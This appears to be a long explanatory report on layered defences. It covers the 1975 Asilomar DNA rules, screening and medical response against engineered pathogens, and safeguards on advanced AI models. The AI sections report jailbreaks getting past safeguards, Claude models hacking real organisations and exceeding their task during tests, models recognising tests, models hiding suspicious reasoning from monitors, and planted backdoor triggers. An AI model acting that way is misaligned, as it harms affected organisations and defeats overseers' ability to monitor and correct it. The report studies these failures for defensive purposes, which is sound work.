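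The revision also made further changes easier. Anyone could propose a change. NIH would publish the proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting of the national committee, the committee would vote on it, and an NIH official would then decide. From then until August 1982, NIH changed the guidelines about every three months while funding further research on the risks. It exempted many more experiments, lowered the containment requirements for others, and required fewer researchers to get approval in advance.

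By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without any demonstrated hazard. This is strong evidence that most of the research was safe, but much weaker evidence that containment worked. If the bacteria were harmless, they could have escaped regularly without making anyone ill. The record also can't show that the strict early rules saved any lives, but they were a sensible precaution in 1975, when nobody knew whether the bacteria were harmless.

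### Why caution was affordable

City fire codes and aviation rules grew stricter after people died, whereas the biologists restricted their own work before any accident and regained their freedom as evidence accumulated. Their approach suits a technology whose first accident might be very large, because it doesn't rely on disasters for lessons. It requires a safe way to test whether the fear is justified, and people willing to relax the rules if it isn't. Nuclear regulators had less success with relaxing rules.

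Stopping was also unusually easy. The field was small enough for Berg to draw up the final guest list for Asilomar himself, and most of the researchers depended on public grants and had few products or customers. By the time thousands of laboratories were using the technique, the rules were much looser. Commercial work soon accounted for at least 95 percent of its use, according to Scheffler, and conditions on NIH grants do not bind companies that don't take them.

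Critics objected at the time that scientists were judging their own work. Science for the People, a left-wing group that included molecular biologists, wrote to the meeting that the profession could not regulate the research wisely by itself. The scientists had an interest in resuming work, and the polyoma transcript suggests that this interest affected which tests they ran. But they also had the expertise, and outsiders who looked closely sometimes agreed with them. The Cambridge board, whose members mostly had no stake in the research, ended up close to NIH's position.

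The organisers also left deliberate misuse off the agenda, which was a more important gap. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted in GMWatch (2025), observed that they concentrated "on the means, not the ends". Governments dealt with weapons separately, through the Biological Weapons Convention. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union joined the convention and sent scientists to Asilomar while secretly expanding its biological weapons programme.

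The two kinds of containment would have offered little protection against such a programme. Someone who wants to spread a disease will choose a hardy organism and take it out of the laboratory, so both layers fail together. Checks on orders for manufactured DNA, which address misuse more directly, came decades later.

### The 2025 anniversary meeting

In February 2025 some 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. They published 27 separate statements, which they called entreaties (Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*). The subjects included mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, and biotechnology's overlap with AI. The group reached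 no joint verdict on whether to use the 1975 model again.

At the 2025 Asilomar meeting, an entreaty needed the names of only 30 participants, about a tenth of those present, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. In 1975, nearly all the participants had backed a single set of rules, which NIH's new advisory committee adopted the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The 2025 meeting covered a much wider range of subjects and had no comparable funder to enforce the result. In an open statement reported in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), campaigners and academics outside the meeting challenged the democratic legitimacy of any policy it might propose.

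## Engineered pathogens: screening, detection and medical response

Containment rules like those from Asilomar do little against deliberate misuse, so defence against engineered pathogens needs more layers. Early layers limit what people can learn or design with AI models, screen synthetic DNA orders, and control who works with dangerous organisms. Later layers detect an outbreak, trace its source, and protect or treat the people exposed.

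*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, is the broadest recent survey of this chain. It argues that threats of punishment and barriers to access no longer deter biological attacks well enough, and that defences should convince potential attackers that a pathogen would not spread far or gain them anything. These defences would still limit the harm if an attacker misjudged the odds and attacked anyway.

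### AI models and biological data

The leading AI developers test their models for dangerous biological knowledge and block some requests. A few also restrict training data. The developers of Evo 2, a 2025 model that can analyze and generate DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. These limits are largely voluntary, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose making safety tests and incident reports compulsory for the most capable models, and creating a federal office to control access to the most sensitive biological data.

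How much this layer matters depends on how much AI helps untrained people. The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half only the internet.

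| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. A later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

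AI helps novices much more with written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, and the AI-assisted novices beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in 2025, people using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet.

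Together these results suggest that in 2025 practical skill was still a barrier, even though AI had made knowledge much easier to get. The laboratory trial used models that are well over a year old, so the barrier may already be lower. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) judged that language models could give "meaningful technical guidance" throughout the process of engineering a pathogen.

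### What happens to a DNA order

Even with excellent advice, someone must turn a design on a computer into physical DNA before it can infect anyone. Researchers usually order this DNA from a company, so screening synthesis orders is a natural way to stop misuse.

Suppliers that screen orders first use software to look for similarities to the DNA of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under the US framework of 2024, an order generally counted as a match if the known sequence most similar to it belonged to a regulated organism or toxin. Dangerous organisms share many ordinary genes with harmless ones, so a match doesn't prove danger, and someone with biological training usually has to review it.

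The supplier also checks the customer. It may confirm their identity, contact their institution and ask what the DNA is for. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a US health department page, describes guidance under which suppliers and customers should verify every recipient of a sequence of concern and keep records of transfers. If the answers are satisfactory, the supplier makes the DNA. Otherwise it can refuse the order and report it.

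Until now the supplier has made most of these decisions. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 framework let suppliers choose their own screening software and exempt matches that posed no known risk. A supplier loses a sale by refusing an order, so it has a reason to resolve doubtful cases in the customer's favour. But large suppliers also have reputations to protect, which probably explains why many began screening long before any government asked.

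Checking customers is harder than checking sequences. Edward You, a former FBI agent who worked on the first federal guidance in 2010, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the experts involved knew much more about what people were ordering than about why. A customer with a genuine university post can still intend harm.

### How AI-redesigned proteins passed the software

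Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, tested the software part of screening in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

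The programs caught nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. The weakest reportedly flagged only about 23 percent. After the developers repaired the software, the programs flagged about 72 percent of the redesigned proteins on average, and about 97 percent of those that computer models rated most likely to keep their harmful function. The 97 percent figure matters more, because a redesigned toxin that no longer works is not a threat. But the ratings are predictions, not laboratory measurements, so nobody knows how many of the 3 percent still missed are dangerous.

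The team handled the discovery much as security researchers handle a software flaw. It told governments, DNA suppliers and the makers of screening software about the problem in confidence, and spent about ten months on fixes before making it public. *Science* agreed to leave the most sensitive data and methods out of the paper. Researchers who want them must apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit in Geneva, which checks who they are and why they need the material.

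Researchers created this near miss on purpose, and much of the history of screening has depended on such demonstrations. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace that history to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from manufactured DNA. In 2006 a newspaper bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the buyer properly. Screening has therefore developed incrementally, without an attack to prompt it.

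The rules changed much more slowly than the software. Voluntary federal guidance came eight years after the poliovirus experiment, and a requirement tied to federal funding followed fourteen years later.

### The US policy of 5 November 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days. The White House published the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late. Its requirements phase in over 340 days, so the last should take effect around 11 October 2027.

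The U.S. DNA screening policy requires recipients of federal funding for life science research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from approved suppliers. The policy changes most of the steps in screening, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

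| Step | Requirement under the new policy |
|---|---|
| Checking the sequence | Suppliers screen every order of 50 or more units (DNA or RNA letters) |
| Choosing the software | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) verifies and attacks it in tests |
| Defining a dangerous sequence | NIST maintains the list and the algorithm |
| Checking the customer | Suppliers verify every customer |
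| Reporting | Flagged orders go directly to federal authorities such as the FBI; suppliers also report concerns they can't resolve |
| Keeping records | At least eight years |
| Benchtop machines | New machines refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |

NIST, rather than each supplier, now defines what counts as dangerous. Suppliers still question customers and resolve most doubtful orders, but direct reporting makes it harder for a supplier to ignore a warning. Customers also have a strong reason to comply, because an institution can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

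The 50-unit threshold is stricter than the 200-unit one used in the first stage of the 2024 framework. Shorter sequences are more likely to resemble something dangerous by chance, so a lower threshold also produces more false alarms for suppliers to investigate.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports, in Chinese, comments that biologists made to *Science* about new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money for all the work it must do in a short time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the rules will make DNA harder to misuse, but finds some of the wording vague and criticises the length threshold. He also points out that the rules cover only federally funded researchers, and hopes suppliers will respond by screening everyone.

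Gronvall is the most sceptical of the three about how much screening can achieve. The policy applies only in the United States, does not block other ways of making a dangerous pathogen, and does not require owners to replace the many benchtop machines already in use. Gronvall supports screening as one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

### Buyers and suppliers outside the policy

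About a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, put the US share of world purchases of manufactured DNA at 30 to 40 percent. If the policy applies to three-quarters of US purchases, it directly covers roughly 23 to 30 percent of purchases worldwide. The true figure may be lower, because drug companies buy a lot of DNA with their own money. The policy could indirectly reach much further, since a supplier with some federally funded customers may find it simpler to screen all its customers.

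Several governments have gone further on paper, but none of the broader mandates below was in force by early December 2026.

| Place | Measure | Who would have to screen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | All suppliers selling to US customers | Bills in both houses of Congress |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell manufactured DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
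| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, as the guidance is voluntary | In use |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers as well as public bodies | Stalled over other provisions |

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced the US bill in January 2026. It would also set up audits and adversarial tests of suppliers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Representative August Pfluger introduced a House version on 31 August, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee. On 3 December a group of organisations urged Congress to pass the Act, according to a Johns Hopkins release carried by Targeted News Service. If Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to introduce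 new bills. The proposed EU law has the clearest penalty, a fine of up to 5 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue.

Compulsory screening has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for it in June 2026, alongside Nobel laureates and leaders of DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies' signatures are more persuasive, because AI executives give up little by asking for rules on another industry. The signers call the evidence about AI's present effect on biological threats "genuinely mixed" but argue that screening is worthwhile either way, according to the full text in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

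Even a universal US law would leave many foreign suppliers uncovered. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Some of the others may screen without saying so. China has no national screening rules, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to an industry consortium whose members promise to screen.

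The charity Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. With 700 suppliers, meeting the first goal could still leave up to 140 that don't do both. The overall percentage is a poor measure because an attacker chooses where to order. Sentinel therefore also wants to keep it hard for a would-be attacker to tell which suppliers are lax.

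Screening may also get weaker. In the Sentinel article *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) warn that recent advances in DNA assembly and AI agents have left many current methods inadequate without further repairs. They remain optimistic about the repairs, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it became much less robust. They have campaigned for screening, so it is to their credit that they say in advance they might abandon it.

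### Laboratories

Turning a dangerous sequence into a living pathogen usually takes a laboratory. In the United States, anyone who holds certain listed pathogens must register with the government, and the FBI checks the people who have access. These requirements apply regardless of who funds the work, but many other safety rules, including the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, apply mainly to institutions that receive federal money.

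A privately funded laboratory can therefore fall outside both the new screening policy and much of the oversight of research. The two layers share this gap because both depend on government funding. Federal agents recently found an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas, which gave American officials some warning of what can happen outside the system. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a single law for high-risk research, with rules based on the danger of the work. The rules would cover every laboratory, including cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and machines do the experiments.

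Wider rules would not stop a trusted insider. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefence scientist whose job gave him legitimate access to anthrax.

### Detecting an outbreak and tracing its source

If prevention fails, the speed of the response matters. For example, if infections double every four days, a week's delay more than triples the number of people infected when action begins, and a month's delay multiplies it by about 180.

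Most outbreaks are detected when a doctor notices unusual cases and sends samples to a laboratory. This works well for strange or severe illnesses, but a disease that looks like influenza can spread for weeks before anyone notices. US health authorities also test wastewater and some arriving air travellers. Routine tests usually check for pathogens chosen in advance, so they could miss a new one.

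Metagenomic sequencing avoids that problem by reading all the genetic material in a sample. Researchers have used it on wastewater, but no country has a complete national system. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to require one, with legal targets for coverage and speed. A dedicated fund would release extra money automatically in an emergency. Funding is probably the weakest point of this layer, since a monitoring system has to keep running through years when there is nothing to find.

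Buying detectors is not enough, as an earlier US government programme, BioWatch, shows. From 2003 it placed air samplers in more than 30 cities to detect a biological attack. Results could take up to 36 hours because workers had to take the filters to a laboratory, and the tests covered only a few agents.

Investigators then have to establish whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. FELIX, a research programme run by the US intelligence agencies, developed ways to find signs of engineering in an organism's DNA. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose turning it into a permanent service with a reference library of laboratories' characteristic methods. Screening records could also help investigators trace an order that seemed harmless when the supplier filled it.

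Attribution is too slow to contain an outbreak. The FBI took almost seven years to name Bruce Ivins as the suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, and he killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. Faster attribution might still deter a government that fears retaliation, and it could stop an attacker from striking again.

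### Vaccines and the lessons of COVID-19

COVID-19 provides the best measurements of how quickly the later layers work in a fast-spreading pandemic. Whatever its origin, the virus was new to doctors, and people had no immunity to it. Times in the table start from the day Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

| Date | Event | Days from publication |
|---|---|---|
| Around November 2019 | First human infections, according to genetic estimates | About 2 months before |
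| 31 December 2019 | World Health Organization (WHO) learns of a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan | 11 before |
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the genome | 0 |
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and US government scientists settle their vaccine's design; Thailand confirms the first case outside China | 2 |
| 11 March 2020 | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | 60 |
| 16 March 2020 | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
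| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| 8 December 2020 | Britain starts mass vaccination | 332 |
| End of 2021 | About half the world's people have had a full initial course | 720 |

Designing the vaccine took two days, while testing it and preparing to make it took most of a year. Vaccinating half the world took another year. Better design tools, including AI, can therefore save little time unless trials and factories get faster too.

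Watson and colleagues used a model to estimate that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in their first year of use (*The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, 2022). But countries had already reported more than 1.5 million deaths before Britain gave its first dose.

Two targets now guide much of the planning. The 7-1-7 target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven more to begin an effective response. The 100 Days Mission, which the vaccine coalition CEPI promotes and the G7 has endorsed, aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and manufacture within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat.

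A COVID-19 vaccine that met the second target, counting from the release of the virus's genome, would have been ready on 20 April 2020. Countries had reported roughly 170,000 deaths by then, about a ninth of the number reported by the time large-scale vaccination began. The target is therefore well worth pursuing, but meeting it would not have stopped the pandemic, because the virus was already on every inhabited continent and billions of people would still have been waiting for a dose.

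A vaccine against an engineered pathogen could take longer to develop than the COVID-19 vaccines did. Their designers could draw on years of research into the related viruses behind SARS and MERS, and the next threat may come from a family that scientists know less well. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore recommend preparing prototype vaccines for the most worrying virus families. The US government has moved partly in the other direction. In August 2025 the health department announced it was winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna and Pfizer had produced so quickly.

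Treatments can arrive sooner if doctors test drugs they already have. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first COVID-19 patient on 19 March 2020 and reported less than three months later that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. It was fast because hospitals across the country joined one simple trial. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want major US hospitals to keep staff and contracts for such trials in place permanently, so that nobody has to negotiate contracts during an emergency.

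They also propose a reserve of laboratories, computing power and factories, modelled on an arrangement under which US airlines commit to providing aircraft to the military in a crisis. Companies would agree in advance to switch to emergency work. This could shorten the slowest part of the COVID-19 timeline, but someone would have to pay to keep the capacity ready.

### Buildings and supplies

Masks, ventilation and air filters can protect people before anyone has identified a pathogen or made a vaccine. They work against many airborne diseases, natural or engineered. They also depend unusually little on the earlier layers, since a mistake in DNA screening doesn't make them less effective.

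The technology to clean indoor air already exists. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published a standard for how much clean air a building needs during an outbreak, but it is voluntary unless a government or owner adopts it. Germicidal ultraviolet lamps can inactivate microbes in the air, though few public buildings have them. Owners will tend to install too little of this equipment, because much of the benefit goes to people outside the building whom the occupants would otherwise have infected.

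Supplies were one of the weakest layers in 2020. That March, US officials said the national stockpile held about 1 percent of the masks the country would need in a severe pandemic. Countries then competed for supplies from the same factories, many of them in China. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues find that American drug makers also depend on Chinese suppliers for many of their ingredients. They recommend more domestic production and sourcing from allies. A pandemic can close factories and borders when demand is highest, so stocks bought beforehand are more reliable than contracts for later delivery.

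## Advanced AI models: safeguards inside and around the developer

The company that builds an advanced AI model controls most of the safeguards on it. The company chooses the training data, trains the model to behave well, filters requests and answers, and decides who may use it. Developers increasingly call this combination defence in depth, according to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report. The supplement describes four layers: training, deployment, monitoring after deployment, and the resilience of society.

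These safeguards have to deal with two dangers. A user may ask for help with something harmful, or the model may do something harmful that nobody asked for.

| Layer | Against a dangerous request | Against a misbehaving model | If anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out dangerous knowledge | Leave out examples of bad conduct | Remains, but users can train the model on more data |
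| Training for good conduct | Teach the model to refuse | Teach it to stay within its task | Users can undo it |
| Filters | Block the request or the answer | Block a dangerous action | Users can leave them out |
| Monitoring | Spot users who keep trying | Check the model's reasoning and actions | The developer sees nothing |
| Staged release | Start with trusted customers | Start with low-risk tasks | Ends once the model is public |
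| Outside review | Test what the model can help with | Look for hidden bad conduct | Possible, but nobody can recall the model |
| Law | Punish misuse | Make the developer manage the risk | Still applies, if authorities can find the user |

### How a dangerous request gets through

A developer's earliest chance to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this may work better against complex tasks, such as weapons development, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. But training sets are too large for anyone to be sure that all the harmful material is gone. Removing it can also weaken useful abilities, since the same programming skills serve both ordinary users and hackers.

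Developers train models to refuse harmful requests they could otherwise answer. They do this partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. They also attack their own models and train them to resist such attacks. Finally, they place classifiers around the model, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and can block either.

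A persistent attacker can often get past these safeguards. Sophisticated attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time, according to developers' figures for models released up to mid-2025. If the tries were independent, a success rate of one in fifteen per try would produce that result. Monitoring therefore matters even when it misses the first attempt, because it lets the developer cut off an account before the tenth.

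Developers can also search for flaws in their own safeguards. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, completed a goal of building an automated system that finds ways past its weapons classifiers. The target was to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding such flaws (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). Anthropic set the target and judged its own result, but a target based on outsiders' performance is harder to meet by accident than most internal targets.

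A staged release limits the damage from remaining gaps in safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations. This allows time to prepare defences, but doesn't make the model safer.

Outside testers may examine a model before release, but their tests must be hard enough to show what it can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly based on extra information from Anthropic. An outside test that depends on information from the developer is not a fully separate layer of safety.

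### When the model does the harm

Testing whether a model will misbehave on its own is harder than testing whether it will answer dangerous questions, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The full International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases from that year in which Claude models broke into the systems of real companies or organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. As is usual in such tests, Claude was running without the safeguards against hacking that released models have.

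With those safeguards off, the main protection left was isolation from the internet, and one mistake removed it. The operators at Chernobyl had also disabled safety systems to run a test. The four incidents had a common cause, since the same outside partner had built the tests in all of them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately ran a hacking test of Claude Mythos 5 without isolating it from the internet. Internet access was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time but no longer is. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

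Anthropic was slow to find all of its own incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. Staff discovered the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, after they came across transcripts that the search had missed. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Seven months is a long response delay when developers release several models a year, but the failures were small enough to learn from, as an incremental regime requires.

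### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models lose most of these layers. A user who runs a model on a private computer can leave out the filters, and the developer can't monitor use, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. Training for good conduct stays in the model, but users can train it away. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse "unlearning", a technique meant to remove dangerous knowledge after training.

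Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data seems to be a more lasting safeguard, because the user then has to train the missing knowledge into the model. Developers can also hide an identifying pattern in the model's parameters, which may help investigators trace the model after a crime. Any further protection depends on law and on defences outside the model, such as DNA screening.

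In late 2025, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Safeguards on a closed model therefore delay access to a dangerous ability by some months, unless developers of open-weight models keep that ability out of their models.

### How often safeguards miss the same thing

Developers who stack several filters usually assume that the filters make different mistakes. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of dangerous cases that two filters miss, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is then

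p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With no correlation, the second part disappears and the miss rates multiply. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how far this holds for safeguards on AI agents, which are models that take actions such as running commands or changing files. The data covered 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. The five safeguards were a set of 174 fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in the text of an action, and four AI models acting as judges.

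Two of the judges each missed 10.5 percent of the dangerous actions. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1 percent of the time, but this happened 5.2 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.43. The rules missed 13.4 percent of the dangerous actions, but the rules and one of those judges both missed the same action only 1.3 percent of the time, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their mistakes were independent.

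Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that, with the same average miss rate, would let through as many cases. For the two judges, that number is ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3. In the table, a referral to a human counts as a miss.

| Safeguards | Equivalent number of independent layers |
|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| All four AI judges | 1.65 |
| Rules and one AI judge | 1.9 to 2.1 |

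Four judges therefore counted as fewer layers than one judge and a list of rules. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. A judge from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek together counted as 1.26 layers. Improving one layer could also fail to improve the whole system. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but a group of three judges had already stopped every additional action it caught.

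These results favour mixing different kinds of safeguard, but they don't show that rules are enough. The rules missed 53 percent of cases from an area they did not cover well. On 558 cases from another team, the result of combining rules with a judge was only about halfway between what complete overlap and independence would produce. Yang also developed the rule system and took the main test cases from the same project. The tests included no attacker trying to get around the safeguards, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

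Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use attackers that adapted to each safeguard. They tested seven safeguards on two older open-weight models with 100 harmful requests, and checked whether the same requests got past different safeguards. Some requests are easy to get answered even without a safeguard, which is enough to make the results for different safeguards correlate. Two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, and none of the 21 pairs of safeguards clearly exceeded this baseline. An earlier version of the study, which Yang cites, reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.75. Given the baseline, those figures don't show that the safeguards share weaknesses.

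The seven safeguards varied widely in effectiveness. A separate AI model that checked requests and answers cut the main attack's success rate from 74 percent to 3 percent, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. A second type of attack, which took a thirtieth of the effort, still succeeded against the separate model 19 percent of the time. Another safeguard distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones well in ordinary tests, but blocked none of the attackers' prompts.

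The seven safeguards together also refused 83 percent of harmless test requests, compared with the 60 percent that Alotaibi and Ahmed would have predicted from testing them one at a time. Adding safeguards can therefore make a model much more annoying to use without making it much safer, which gives a company a commercial reason to remove some of them.

### Seven alignment techniques and what could defeat them

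Filters are a second line of defence against a misbehaving model. The first is alignment, which means training or designing the model to act as people intend. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether seven alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions.

They considered seven conditions:

- Developers are unwilling to pay the technique's cost, including any loss of performance.
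- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good conduct in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
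|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates them against written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a human picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
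| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the result | 2 |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models. But they share five of the seven conditions, so using all three adds much less protection than three independent techniques would. Only Scientist AI avoids the last condition, but Dung and Mai expect it to be considerably less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason not to use it.

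Debate and representation engineering are the most promising pair of layers. The only condition that clearly defeats both is that a model's good conduct doesn't carry over to new situations. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model, so the pair is still a research proposal.

Dung and Mai call their comparison exploratory. They marked each technique by theoretical argument, without experiments. A mark means that a technique could fail under some condition, not that it probably would, so two techniques with the same marks might still fail at different times. Some marks are debatable. For example, Dung and Mai don't mark iterated amplification for deception or collusion in their results table, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both, which would raise its number of marks from two to four. They also left out monitoring, testing and regulation, which may fail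 for quite different reasons.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry about cheap techniques. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study in which researchers planted a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. Human feedback, training on good examples and training against attacks could together fail to remove it. Because the researchers planted the trigger themselves, the study shows that these techniques can fail together, but not how often they will.

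### Safeguards that weaken each other

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of bad intentions, usually with another AI. This works only if the model has no incentive to hide what it is doing, and developers can create one without meaning to.

Training meant to improve a model's behavior can make that behavior harder to monitor. According to research cited by Bengio and colleagues, when developers give a model feedback based on its written reasoning, it may learn to conceal the suspicious steps while still producing the unwanted results. Anyone who watched only the written reasoning would then think that training was going well.

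At least one leading developer has run this risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi writes that the errors described in Anthropic's August 2026 report included exposing models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot" and running agents with access to sensitive resources without monitoring.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other for more mundane reasons. *The Price of Safety* (2026) combined four defences for an AI agent's memory, and one component failed on every question because the others had cut off its access. The crash made the fault obvious, but the paper notes that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

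### The bumpers proposal

*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay Anthropic published in 2025, makes the case for aligning AI incrementally. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The essay argues that researchers probably won't understand alignment well enough in time to get it right at the first attempt, and proposes that they concentrate on catching misaligned models and trying again.

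Developers would first train a model as well as they can. During training they would test it with many methods at once, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If a test showed a warning sign, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage and retrain. Once the model passed, they would release it gradually and keep monitoring it. If repeated attempts at training failed in the same way, they would change plans.

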